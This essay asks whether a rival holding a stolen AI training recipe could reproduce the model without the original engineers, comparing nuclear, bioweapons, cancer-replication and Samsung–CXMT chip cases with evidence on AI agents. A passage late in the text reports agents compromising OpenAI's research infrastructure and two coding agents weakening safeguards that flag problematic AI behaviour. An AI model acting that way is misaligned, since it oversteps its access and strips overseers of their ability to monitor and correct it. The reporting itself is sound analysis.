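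Iraq shows the limits of buying skill in the form of equipment and software. Its programme began in the mid-1970s and bought specialised equipment and weapons-relevant computer programs, with the equipment coming from companies in several Western countries. Its scientists also searched the published literature thoroughly. By 1991 they had produced at least five designs but no final one, and they had not enriched enough uranium for a bomb. Inspectors had an unusually full view of the programme after the Gulf War, and MacKenzie and Spinardi quote one assessment that its Achilles heel was a "lack of skilled personnel".

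### Delay and denial

Missing know-how can delay a programme or make success impossible, and the evidence for delay is good. Iran lost weeks, the American government lost a year over Fogbank, and Pakistan reportedly spent several years on a design that already worked. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" and not a show stopper. He expects a programme without it to fail more often at first, cost more and take longer.

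There is much less evidence that missing know-how has ever stopped a determined government for good. Iraq and Libya never got a bomb, but war ended Iraq's programme and a political decision ended Libya's. Israel had also bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, which forced Iraq onto a harder route. Iraq might have succeeded with another five or ten years. Other governments may have given up quietly because the work was too hard, and historians are less likely to know about those attempts, so the record probably makes success look somewhat easier than it was.

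When MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote, every country's first known nuclear test seemed to have worked, and they acknowledged that this counted against a strong version of their view. North Korea's first test, in 2006, released so little energy that most outside experts considered it a partial failure. The main reason for the earlier successes is probably that governments needed their first test to work and accepted years of delay to improve its chances. The nuclear material was by far the most expensive part, so it made sense to spend heavily on trials without it.

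The United States founded the Livermore laboratory in 1952 as a competitor to Los Alamos. Its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written, and it could draw on the country's existing stock of nuclear material. But only a small minority of its staff had designed weapons before, and the two laboratories were on bad terms, which made it hard for Livermore to ask for help.

Livermore's first two tests, in the spring of 1953, both failed. One was so weak that it left the test tower standing. A hydrogen bomb test the next year released less than a tenth of the expected energy. The laboratory had its first success in March 1955.

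Livermore had deliberately chosen not to copy Los Alamos, and its failures came from trying new designs. It might well have succeeded at once if it had rebuilt an existing weapon, so this may not be the clear case of missing tacit knowledge that Dennis takes it to be. The case does show that a team with all the documents can fail three times and still succeed within two years of its first attempt, if it can keep trying.

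For a government that wants to stop a weapons programme, delaying it can be almost as useful as preventing it, provided someone acts during the delay. Dennis thinks the time that a programme spends acquiring skills gives diplomacy and economic pressure a chance to work. MacKenzie and Spinardi hoped that after disarmament, the time needed to regain lost know-how would let intelligence agencies detect an attempt to rebuild the bomb before it succeeded.

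## Biotechnology protocols, chip-making recipes and the comparison with AI

Nuclear programmes are too few and too secret to show how often written instructions fail. Biology is better evidence, because biologists publish their methods and other laboratories try to repeat them. The case most like a stolen training recipe comes from memory chips, where an engineer allegedly copied out his employer's manufacturing steps by hand and took them to a competitor.

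### Biological weapons programmes

Biological weapons need less equipment than nuclear ones, and much of the science behind them is public. But in *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues that a programme needs more than information and experts to make them. She says it also depends on what she calls intangible factors, such as how its managers organise the work and how freely its scientists learn from one another.

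One of her cases is a Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, that had to take over work in the 1980s that another Soviet site had already developed. The plant received the documents and some of the other site's staff, but it still needed several years.

This is more than the rival would get. But some of the experienced staff came too, so a lack of experienced people can't explain the whole delay. A new site has its own equipment, suppliers and habits, and even people who know a process have to make it work again there. Stepnogorsk therefore suggests that a rival who hired the people who wrote the recipe would still have a lot of work to do.

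Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found the same constraints in smaller programmes, including those of South Africa and of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. She thinks secrecy makes them worse, because a covert programme must restrict who talks to whom. An AI company with stolen files might have a mild form of this problem. If it let only a few trusted engineers see the files, the people running its cluster might not know why a particular setting mattered.

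Anyone who looks for bad management in a failed programme will probably find it, which weakens this evidence. Aum had few trained scientists, and nobody can rerun its programme with better managers to see what would have changed. This objection applies less to the Soviet case because the plant eventually succeeded.

Kathleen Vogel, a biochemist who became a social scientist, studied a civilian experiment in which researchers at Stony Brook in New York built poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. The experiment, in 2002, alarmed people who feared that terrorists could do the same. Vogel found that the team had relied heavily on skills built up over years as well as on written protocols, according to The New Atlantis' *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?* One step depended on small tricks and on what the researchers could see or feel, and the published experiment proved impossible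 to repeat without these.

Her finding shows that the people who succeeded used tacit knowledge, but it leaves open whether a competent team could have worked out the same tricks, given time. Vogel doubts that terrorists could easily exploit published work in this field, but NC State's *The Devil's in the Details* reports that her paper also found large gaps in what policymakers understand about everyday laboratory work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, governments worried that its weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad, but in *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, Vogel calls the way such knowledge travels "poorly understood".

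### Repeating published experiments

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which began in 2013, selected 193 experiments from 53 influential papers for other laboratories to repeat. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes the obstacles to repeating them.

The team first tried to write a complete protocol for each experiment using only the published paper. It did not manage this for a single one. It then graded how much clarification it needed from the original authors:

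| Clarification needed | Experiments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| Few details | 17 | 9% |
| Some | 77 | 40% |
| Moderate | 60 | 31% |
| Strong | 29 | 15% |
| Extreme | 10 | 5% |

Most of the missing details were ordinary, such as catalogue numbers, quantities and timings. The original researchers could have written them down, but journals limit the length of papers, and people tend to report what they think is important. Collins calls this relational tacit knowledge, and an email was often enough to get it. The original researchers were very or extremely helpful for 41 per cent of the experiments. For 32 per cent they gave no help or never replied, as would always be the case for the rival.

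Documents could not have replaced some of the materials. For 136 of the experiments, the team needed one that nobody sold, such as a particular cell line, and the original researchers were willing to share it for 94 of them. The nearest equivalent in AI is probably the trained classifier that a data pipeline uses to score web pages.

Outside experts reviewed the protocols before laboratory work started, but 67 per cent of them still needed changes once the work began. The laboratories could carry out only 41 per cent of those changes, and they finished 50 of the 193 experiments.

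The zero in the first row applies only to a published paper, the least detailed kind of leak. The 67 per cent is more worrying for a rival with internal documents, because by that stage the project had already questioned the authors and had its plans checked. A change may be small, though, and the project was trying to follow the original methods closely. A rival only wants an equally good model, so it can depart from the recipe wherever a different method works.

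A rival that steals the recipe for a model already on sale also has an advantage over the cancer laboratories, because it knows that the recipe worked at least once. When a laboratory can't reproduce a published finding, the finding itself may be wrong.

Some of the original researchers thought the project's approach was wrong. KPBS (2017) reports that one of them, Irving Weissman, offered to train the replicators in his laboratory. The replicators declined because they wanted to know whether scientists working independently could get the same result. That makes the project a better test here, since the rival would also be working independently.

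Mina Bissell, a cancer biologist, recommends the kind of visit that Weissman offered. In *The risk of the replication drive*, she discusses the drug company Amgen, which could confirm only 11 per cent of the important cancer studies it tried to repeat, even after contacting authors and exchanging materials. She thinks the share might have been much higher if companies had sent people to the original laboratories. This is plausible, but it is also convenient for the original researchers, who can always blame a failure on the replicators' technique. Nobody seems to have tested it by sending a random half of the replicators on visits.

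Sharing more than a paper does not always make results reproducible. The Scientist's *Potential Causes of Irreproducibility Revealed* describes five research groups that shared their protocols, materials and cells and still got different results.

But some methods are much easier to copy than others. *Murine mammary stem/progenitor cell isolation* compares several published ways of separating one kind of cell from mouse tissue. A slow method worked consistently from the start, while the faster ones produced very few of the cells the researchers wanted. The researchers concluded that the faster methods were hard to use "without knowing every bit of details from the original authors", not that they were wrong.

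A recipe can therefore be detailed enough for a method that tolerates small mistakes but not for one that is sensitive to them. This is encouraging for someone copying a recent AI model, since developers have been making training more tolerant. Adding QK-norm, for example, ended the loss spikes in the Marin 32B run.

### Beginners without a teacher

All these replicators were trained scientists. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) instead recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on ordinary tasks that together stood in for more dangerous work.

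Half of the participants could use the internet but no language models. The other half could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Hong and colleagues told the participants what they had to achieve in each task but gave them no protocols or training in laboratory technique. Participants could try as often as they liked.

Five of the 76 people who had only the internet completed the three core tasks (6.6 per cent), as did four of the 77 who had language models (5.2 per cent). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent.

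Growing cells was easier than the researchers had expected, given that people usually learn it from a mentor. It takes clean handling and the ability to judge by eye whether the cells are healthy. Of the participants with only the internet, 55 per cent managed it, compared with 69 per cent of those with language models. Participants did much worse on a task in which they had to choose the right components from a list and assemble them. The models often suggested the wrong components, and beginners had no way to tell.

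These results are a reason not to guess from a description which parts of a job are tacit. Within eight weeks, half the beginners managed the skill that seemed to need an apprenticeship, but most failed at the task with more to work out on paper. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, so video may convey some of what written instructions leave out.

The trial was too small to show whether language models help a little. Hong and colleagues' best estimate is that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but anything from 0.7 to 2.6 times would fit the data. People with the models did get further, and a larger share of them than of people without the models completed the step in 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The models are also now more than a year old.

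The results were clearer for computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised beginners' accuracy on biology problems from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, and their average score on one coding task from 0.17 to 0.78. Training an AI model is almost entirely computer-based, so the laboratory trial probably understates what an inexperienced AI team could do with such help.

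Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expects new tools to help less than this suggests. New technologies such as AI create problems that require new expertise, according to a summary of her views by George Mason University (2024), where she teaches. The laboratory trial gives her view some support, because participants needed to know some biology to spot a model's mistakes.

### Afrigen's vaccine

Experienced people can reproduce a product without the original team's help. In 2021 the World Health Organization chose Afrigen, a small biotechnology company in Cape Town, to lead a centre that would teach poorer countries to make mRNA vaccines. Moderna declined to help, but by early 2022 Afrigen had made the first laboratory batches of its own version of Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine.

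Afrigen's staff already knew how to formulate vaccines. They worked with scientists at the University of the Witwatersrand who had years of experience making genetic material for gene therapy research, a neighbouring field, and specialists abroad advised them. They also had part of the recipe, because researchers at Stanford had read the vaccine's genetic sequence from leftover doses and put it online, and they had a finished product to compare their own with.

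This resembles the centrifuge programmes that Kemp studied, most of which succeeded without a foreign teacher. It is strong evidence that people can learn a method without contact with its inventors. But Afrigen's laboratory batch, the equivalent of a good trial model in AI, falls far short of an approved vaccine made in bulk, and much of Moderna's unpublished know-how presumably concerns production on that scale.

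### Samsung's process recipe and CXMT

The closest known case to a leaked training recipe concerns DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. Samsung spent five years and 1.6 trillion won, well over a billion dollars, on the process for making its 18-nanometre DRAM chips, and in 2016 it became the first company to develop such a process. Chipmakers record these processes in a Process Recipe Plan. According to TechSpot, Samsung's plan lists about 600 steps, with the equipment settings for each, so that engineers on the factory floor don't have to guess.

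ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) was then a new company in the Chinese city of Hefei. A former Samsung manager surnamed Jeon, who had joined CXMT, told a Seoul court in 2026 that the company had lacked basic laboratory facilities and had not initially planned to do its own research. He said its executives had wanted Samsung's plan from the first day.

Diep Anh (2025) reports in *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China* that South Korean prosecutors accuse a Samsung employee of copying out 600 steps of a chip-making process by hand. According to Radio USA, the notes covered equipment specifications, the order of the steps and ways to raise the yield (the share of chips that work), and the Chinese chipmaker CXMT later used them to reconstruct the process.

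*100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026) reports that the engineer, surnamed Park, filled twelve notebook pages in September 2016. At about fifty steps a page, the notes must have been terse. They were probably much more useful to Park, who had worked on the process at Samsung, than to a stranger.

CXMT also hired people, offering Samsung's engineers at least double their after-tax pay and guaranteeing some of them up to 3 billion won (about $2 million). It had both a written recipe and people who had used it, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

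Jeon testified that CXMT's first version of the recipe was poor, although the company was already recruiting from Samsung. After Park arrived, it quickly completed a plan of 615 steps, whose order hardly changed afterwards. In 2018 CXMT spent 1.5 trillion won ordering equipment for a whole production line at once. Jeon argued that no company would do this without a recipe that was certain to work, and said he was "100 per cent" sure the recipe was Samsung's.

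If he is right, the notes added something the other engineers' experience had not. They also made CXMT confident enough to commit its money, much as Fuchs's papers allowed the Soviet bomb project to pursue fewer approaches. An AI company deciding whether to use its cluster for months on one design would value a proven recipe for the same reason.

However, Jeon is not a neutral witness. He denied the charges throughout his first trial, received a seven-year sentence in April 2026, and confessed only on appeal. He planned equipment spending, so he may have known little about how the engineers worked out each step. Most of the other defendants say that they did not know anyone had brought in a stolen plan, and that former Samsung engineers developed the process by pooling their experience and memories.

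The arguments in court are therefore close to those in the dispute over training recipes, with prosecutors stressing the document and the defence stressing the people. The defence does not suggest that CXMT could have managed without anyone from Samsung, and Park, who brought the notes, came from Samsung himself. The case shows that a recipe and experienced staff together can transfer a very complicated process, but it provides little evidence of what people without that experience could have done with the notebook.

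CXMT started mass-producing 18-nanometre DRAM in 2023, becoming the first company in China and the fourth in the world to do so. That was seven years after Park copied his notes, longer than Samsung had taken to develop the process. But Samsung had been making memory chips for decades, while CXMT had to build its factories and train its workforce. By Jeon's account, the recipe was essentially finished by 2018, so CXMT spent most of the seven years getting a factory to carry it out.

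CXMT has since gone beyond copying. *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*, from Tom's Hardware, puts its share of the world market at 10 per cent. *S.Korean investors reportedly eye Samsung, SK Hynix as CXMT takes global lead* (Tao, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, reports that CXMT announced in August 2026 that it was the first to mass-produce a new standard of mobile memory. In October it announced server memory with a more compact cell design, which its main Korean competitors, Samsung and SK hynix, have only planned. Their shares fell by 7 and 10 per cent respectively, but *CXMT's new DRAM tech to test Korean memory makers' dominance* (Nam, 2026) notes that nobody outside CXMT has confirmed its yields or shipments.

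A company that learns one process by copying it acquires the staff and factories to develop the next, which is what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND meant by a generative advantage. It is impossible to tell how much of CXMT's present skill came from Samsung, because CXMT has since done ten years of its own work.

### Which lessons carry over to AI training

The four fields differ in ways that affect how much a document can transfer. The entries below are rough judgements.

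| | Nuclear weapons | Laboratory biology | Memory chips | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily skill | Some, in making parts | Often a lot | Little, since machines do the work | Almost none |
| Exact copying | Drawings, but not materials or workmanship | Poor, since living material varies | Settings, but each machine differs a little | Code and data exactly, clusters only roughly |
| Cost of a trial | Very high for a full test, lower for parts | Usually low | Moderate for a test batch, very high for a factory | Low for small models, very high at full size |
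| Speed of feedback | Years for a full test | Days to weeks | Weeks to months | Seconds for the loss, weeks for some faults |
| Public expertise | Little on weapons, more in related fields | Wide for ordinary methods | Wide in general, but companies keep processes secret | Wide, except for the largest runs |

The findings about physical skill hardly apply to AI, because starting a training run doesn't require manual dexterity. The trial with beginners suggests that such skill may be less of an obstacle than experts assumed, even in biology.

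The largest difference is that training code can be copied exactly. A laboratory protocol describes a procedure that the reader has to turn back into actions, whereas training code is the procedure itself. The cancer project could not write a single protocol from a paper, so people who have only a technical report, as Meta's engineers did when they set out to match GPT-3, can reasonably expect similar trouble. The project's failure is a poor guide to what someone with the full repository could do.

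Chip-making lies between the two. Samsung's recipe consisted largely of machine settings, which are easy to copy. But two machines of the same model can behave slightly differently, so engineers still have to adjust each one. Computing clusters vary in similar ways, and CXMT's long struggle to turn a finished recipe into a working factory is most relevant here. Still, a cluster is much simpler to set up than a chip factory, because its owner buys finished processors and only has to connect and run them.

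The rival also benefits from cheap trials, especially if it has the original logs to check them against. A biologist whose experiment fails often has only the final result and can't tell which step went wrong. But for faults that appear only at full size or late in a run, the rival is more like a weapons designer, who can test the parts but can't easily risk losing the whole weapon.

AI expertise is also easier to find. According to George Mason University's summary of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's views, knowing the civilian uses of biology does not easily turn into knowing how to make weapons. AI has no such gap between ordinary and frontier work. A student who trains a small model uses much of the same software, and often the same kind of chip, as a company that trains a huge one. The largest runs involve problems the student has never faced, but a rival could still hire a competent team, as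 Afrigen did, without approaching anyone who wrote the recipe.

One lesson that carries over to AI is that people who write a recipe are bad at judging what a stranger will need. Cancer researchers left out catalogue numbers because everyone in their laboratory used the same supplies, and an AI team might leave out which version of weight decay it used for the same reason. The full repository would supply many of these details, but not always the reasons for them.

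The second is that transfer takes time, even when the copier gets nearly everything. Stepnogorsk and CXMT both had documents and staff, and still needed years. Transferring an AI training recipe should be much faster, for the reasons above, but the same delay sets an AI company back further. If the computing needed for a fixed result halves every eight months, the rate Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use, a rival that finishes two months late would have a recipe that needs about 1.2 times as much computing as the best methods at that point. After a year's delay the figure would be 2.8, and after seven years, the time CXMT took, more than a thousand. Samsung's process was still worth copying in 2023, but a training recipe that took that long to master would be nearly worthless.

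## Whether AI agents can replace the missing engineers

AI agents are language models that can run programs, read the results and keep working until a task is done. They now do a large share of the engineering at the leading AI companies. If they can also diagnose a failing training run, the rival could use them for much of the skill it lacks, without hiring anyone who has trained a large model.

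### The argument

The argument has four premises:

- Most of what a recipe leaves out is common practice, which engineers discuss in public code, papers and forums even if the recipe's authors never wrote it down.
- Language models have learned this material and can apply it to code they have not seen before.
- Agents can find faults in a live run, with little expert help.
- The rival can get hold of agents that are good enough.

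If all four are true, agents raise s, the chance that the rival solves a problem the documents don't cover. Take the invented numbers from the earlier model, with ten problems and documents that cover 80 per cent of them. Suppose agents can solve a random half of the problems that defeat the staff.

| Uncovered problems the staff can solve | First-attempt success without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
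| None | 11% | 35% |
| Half | 35% | 60% |
| 95 per cent | 90% | 95% |

Weaker teams gain the most. But assuming that agents solve a random half of the problems is optimistic, because they may solve the same familiar problems as the staff and fail at the same obscure ones.

The premise about common practice is weaker than it looks, because outsiders only know about faults that somebody chose to publish and can't tell how much is missing. QK-norm, z-loss and 32-bit sums are all public, and Hugging Face published its account of the duplicated random seeds in October 2025, so newer models have probably been trained on it. But a model can't learn about a strange fault that a company found last year and kept quiet about.

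### Turning papers into working code

In 2025 two benchmarks tested whether agents could get working results from written descriptions. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, gave agents 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference and asked them to write all the code themselves and reproduce the results. With help from one author of each paper, the researchers divided the work into 8,316 small requirements, arranged as a tree. A language model marks each of the smallest requirements as passed or failed. Each larger requirement gets the weighted average of the grades below it:

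grade = (a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + …) / (a₁ + a₂ + …)

Here g₁ is the grade of the first smaller requirement and a₁ is its weight. An agent can therefore get partial credit for correct code that never produces the paper's result.

The best agent in the main test used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21.0 per cent. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2, or 24.4 when the researchers prevented it from ending its runs early. It scored 43.4 on a version that graded the code without running it, which suggests that its code often looked right but didn't work. Raising the time limit from 12 hours to 36 increased o1's score only to 26.0.

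Starace and colleagues also recruited eight people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts scored 41.4 per cent after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6 per cent for o1. The model was ahead at first because it wrote code quickly, but it made little progress after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day.

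Unlike the rival, the agents had clarifications from the papers' authors, but the rules banned them from using the authors' code, which a full leak would include. Even the humans got less than half of the credit in 48 hours, so skilled people also found a paper alone hard to follow.

The other benchmark, from Meta, is closer to the rival's task. It uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a copy of GPT-2 with 124 million weights to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, competitors cut the time from 45 minutes to under three, partly by inventing Muon, the optimizer that Moonshot AI later used for Kimi K2.

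Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned these records into 19 tasks. The agent starts with the working code of one record and has to match the next. It may get no hint, or a description of the change as an outline of the program, in ordinary prose or as a short paper. Some tests combine these hints. The score is the share of the improvement that the agent recovers:

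share recovered = (old time − agent's time) / (old time − new record's time)

If the old record took ten minutes, the new one takes eight, and the agent's program takes nine, the agent has recovered half of the improvement.

The researchers tested agents built on four of the leading models of the time. The agents started with a working program and could run their code, debug it and try again, and a failed attempt wasted only minutes of computing. Even with detailed hints describing what to change, they struggled to match the human records because they lacked the ability to make the change work. So in mid-2025, a rival could not have relied on agents to carry out a recipe for a much larger model.

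### Agents at work inside AI companies

Those models are now several generations old, and the companies that build their successors use the newer models for real training work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that several of the company's teams had held office hours for researchers whose experiments were failing, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main technical support channels. OpenAI employees quoted in the report said that agents excel at troubleshooting the company's internal infrastructure.

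This is the best evidence that agents can replace some tacit knowledge. People used to get these answers by asking a colleague, and many now ask an agent. But the agents could presumably read OpenAI's code and internal documents, and people could still ask the experts when the agents couldn't answer. A rival with the full repository would have the code and documents but not the experts.

OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that in October agents finished, without human help, 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so some of the improvement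 could come from better delegation.

Success also varied by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for users.

The 79 per cent figure is encouraging for the rival, because watching a run is one of the jobs experienced engineers do. But it doesn't measure how often agents caught a real fault. A healthy run is free of faults most of the time, so a monitor that always reported "no problem" would usually be right. The agents were also watching runs that OpenAI's engineers had set up, with tools those engineers had built.

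The 25 per cent success rate matters even if the rival's first aim is to train a model, because reinforcement learning requires the model to write enormous numbers of answers. The rival needs fast inference code for that, and may have to rewrite it if its chips differ from the original team's. A low success rate is less of a problem here, because engineers can test such code quickly. If each attempt had an independent 25 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of four attempts would succeed would be about 68 per cent. Real attempts would probably share some mistakes, so the true figure would be lower.

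Anthropic's experience is similar. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Leading" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised, and the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. In one example, Claude found and fixed the fault in a broken pipeline, tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

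### Who checks the agents

The rival may not have that engineer. OpenAI found that over six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The people who intervened worked at one of the world's most experienced AI companies. An inexperienced team might not notice that an agent had gone wrong, just as the beginners in the laboratory trial could not tell when a language model had suggested the wrong component.

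Even so, OpenAI's researchers value the agents highly. The Rundown AI describes a survey of 101 of them in which the median respondent would have traded 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, and the other 60 per cent of the team would have stayed. The result suggests that agents can replace some members of an expert team, which is much easier than replacing the whole team's expertise.

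Agents can also do damage. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In October it disclosed that two coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by its AI systems, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI had the staff to find and repair these problems, but a rival that had handed most of its engineering to agents might not notice them until its model turned out badly.

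A small competent team could reduce these risks, for example by having several agents examine the same fault separately, or by rejecting any repair that lacks a test that would have failed before the repair. The rival would then need a few good engineers to supervise the agents, but they would not have to come from the company that wrote the recipe.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task agents can handle. It first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to each model's results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The curve can be written as

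chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

where t is the time a human needs and k sets how quickly success falls on longer tasks. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's time horizon.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimization tasks. These results largely overturn the impression the 2025 benchmarks gave of what agents can do when given a clear description and a working test.

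Hugging Face's team found the bug in SmolLM3 in less than a day once it knew that something was wrong, so an agent may now be able to do that part of the job. But a horizon is only the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. With k set to 1 for illustration, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. A rival that has to solve ten problems in a row needs a success rate well above one half on each, unless it can easily retry the ones it fails.

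How well AI agents perform depends heavily on whether their answers can be checked. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two METR tests that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than humans did.

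The original logs would make silent bugs easier for agents to fix. An agent with the recorded loss curve, the same data and a similar cluster could try a repair, compare its losses with the recorded ones and try again. Agents are best at problems with checkable answers, and the logs would provide a check where the agent would otherwise need judgement. The logs may therefore be more useful to a rival that relies on agents than to one with experienced engineers, who have other ways to tell that something is wrong.

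In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes that AI cannot yet automate AI research and development, based on early evidence from a new test by the research group Epoch AI. But a large part of that work is choosing what to research, and someone copying a finished model can skip most of those choices.

METR's measurements are becoming less certain. METR estimates the length of its tasks by having human experts attempt them, which gets more expensive as the tasks get longer. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation he tried. The horizons were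 less reliable, because a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short.

Ordinary work also seems to be harder for agents than benchmark tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares task lengths at which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time. Benchmark trends predict lengths 33 times those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times those Google found. He estimated the predicted lengths from a different index of model ability, so the exact ratios are doubtful. Still, a training run on an unfamiliar cluster is probably more like the messy work inside OpenAI than like a self-contained test.

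### Private experience and rare faults

A model trained on public text cannot have learned what a company has kept private. Anthropic evidently thinks it has such secrets. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described this as removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Some of that information may be figures about the company's progress rather than techniques.

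Anthropic could redact the information only because somebody had written it down, so a thief with the internal documents might well have it. Stolen documents therefore complement agents by adding what the company kept private to the published knowledge that agents already have. The rival would still lack any private knowledge that nobody had written down.

Agents may also lack practice. Reinforcement learning takes many attempts at each task, which is feasible for a bug that takes minutes to reproduce but expensive for large training runs. In the OpenRSI Index, a planned set of tests for research agents, one run of the pretraining task takes 18,432 H100-hours, or about $37,000 at two dollars an hour. That task is based on Marin's scaling ladder and goes up to models of about 2.5 billion weights.

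A rival could do that many times over. But the training run for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 took roughly four million chip-hours on faster chips, so nobody is going to repeat a run that size thousands of times to train an agent. For faults that appear only at full scale, an agent would have to learn from written accounts or from the few runs it had worked on.

Human engineers have the same problem, since even at a leading company a person may see only a handful of full-scale runs in a career. An agent can read every public logbook in an afternoon, but human engineers have the advantage of having seen what nobody wrote up. This advantage could shrink, because agents now monitor runs at OpenAI and, unlike a person's hunches, their work leaves a written record. If a developer trained its next public model on those records, some of its private experience would end up in a product that its rivals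 can buy.

### Which agents the rival could use

OpenAI's reported success rates come from agents working inside the company, possibly including some that outsiders could not yet use. OpenAI also has stronger models than it sells. In October 2026 it released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model.

A rival could afford to rent the best public models. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices. At that rate, ten engineers would spend about $2.2 million in three months, while a single top researcher at OpenAI often received more than $10 million a year in 2025. But the rival would have to send stolen code to the servers of an American AI company, perhaps the one it had stolen from. That company could notice and close the account.

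Open-weight models avoid this risk because the rival can run them on its own computers. The best of them trail the best closed models by some months. If METR's trend applies to them too, a six-month lag means a time horizon about a third as long, or nine hours instead of 27. That is still much longer than the horizon of any model in 2025.

The rival could also wait for better agents. In a little over seven months, agents' time horizons would double twice. But if algorithms kept improving at the rate in the RAND report, the stolen recipe would by then need nearly twice as much computing as the best methods. A rival with plenty of chips and few good engineers might accept that, but one trying to catch up with the leaders would fall further behind while it waited.

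### Which know-how agents can supply

Agents are most likely to supply practices that engineers share but seldom put in a recipe. An agent with access to the optimizer code can work out which version of weight decay the code uses. If it has only a design memo, it may at least identify the two possible versions and test both in a small model. It can also explain why a line of code adds a chip's position to a random seed, which may keep somebody from deleting it. Much of this is what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, and the decline of OpenAI's office hours suggests that agents already provide a good deal of it.

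AI agents may also supply some collective knowledge. Language models are trained on an enormous number of the engineering community's code reviews, bug reports and arguments, but not on its conversations in private channels. This training gives them a kind of exposure to the community's habits.

Agents can't know the original cluster's history, such as which machines failed in hot weather, unless the stolen files record it. But the rival has little use for that history, because it has different machines. It needs to know its own cluster, which nobody can do until the cluster has run for a while. Agents could help the rival learn this quickly, since they can read every machine's logs day and night.

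The case for agents is weakest when it comes to judgement about expensive decisions. If an agent checked a 60-day run every half hour and wrongly stopped it at 1 per cent of the 2,880 checks, it would interrupt the run about 29 times. An agent that reacted too slowly could let a damaged run continue for weeks. OpenAI's false alarms showed that even experts find these decisions hard, and agents have had fewer chances to see how such decisions turn out. People at OpenAI still decide whether to scale up or pause a system, so the company's success rates are little evidence of how well agents would make those decisions for a rival.

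## What success on the first attempt requires

Training failures differ in how much finished work the team has to throw away. After some, engineers return to a checkpoint and lose a few hours or days. After others, they also have to change the design or settings but can keep their current weights. After the worst, no weights are worth keeping, so the team has to start over, and only these failures count against first-attempt success.

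### Failures sorted by cost

Recovering from a loss spike usually means discarding little training. In one bad episode of the *K2-Horizon* flagship's run, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4. The team rolled back about 2,500 steps, which discarded 0.6 per cent of pretraining. None of the flagship's 40 rollbacks discarded as much as 1 per cent.

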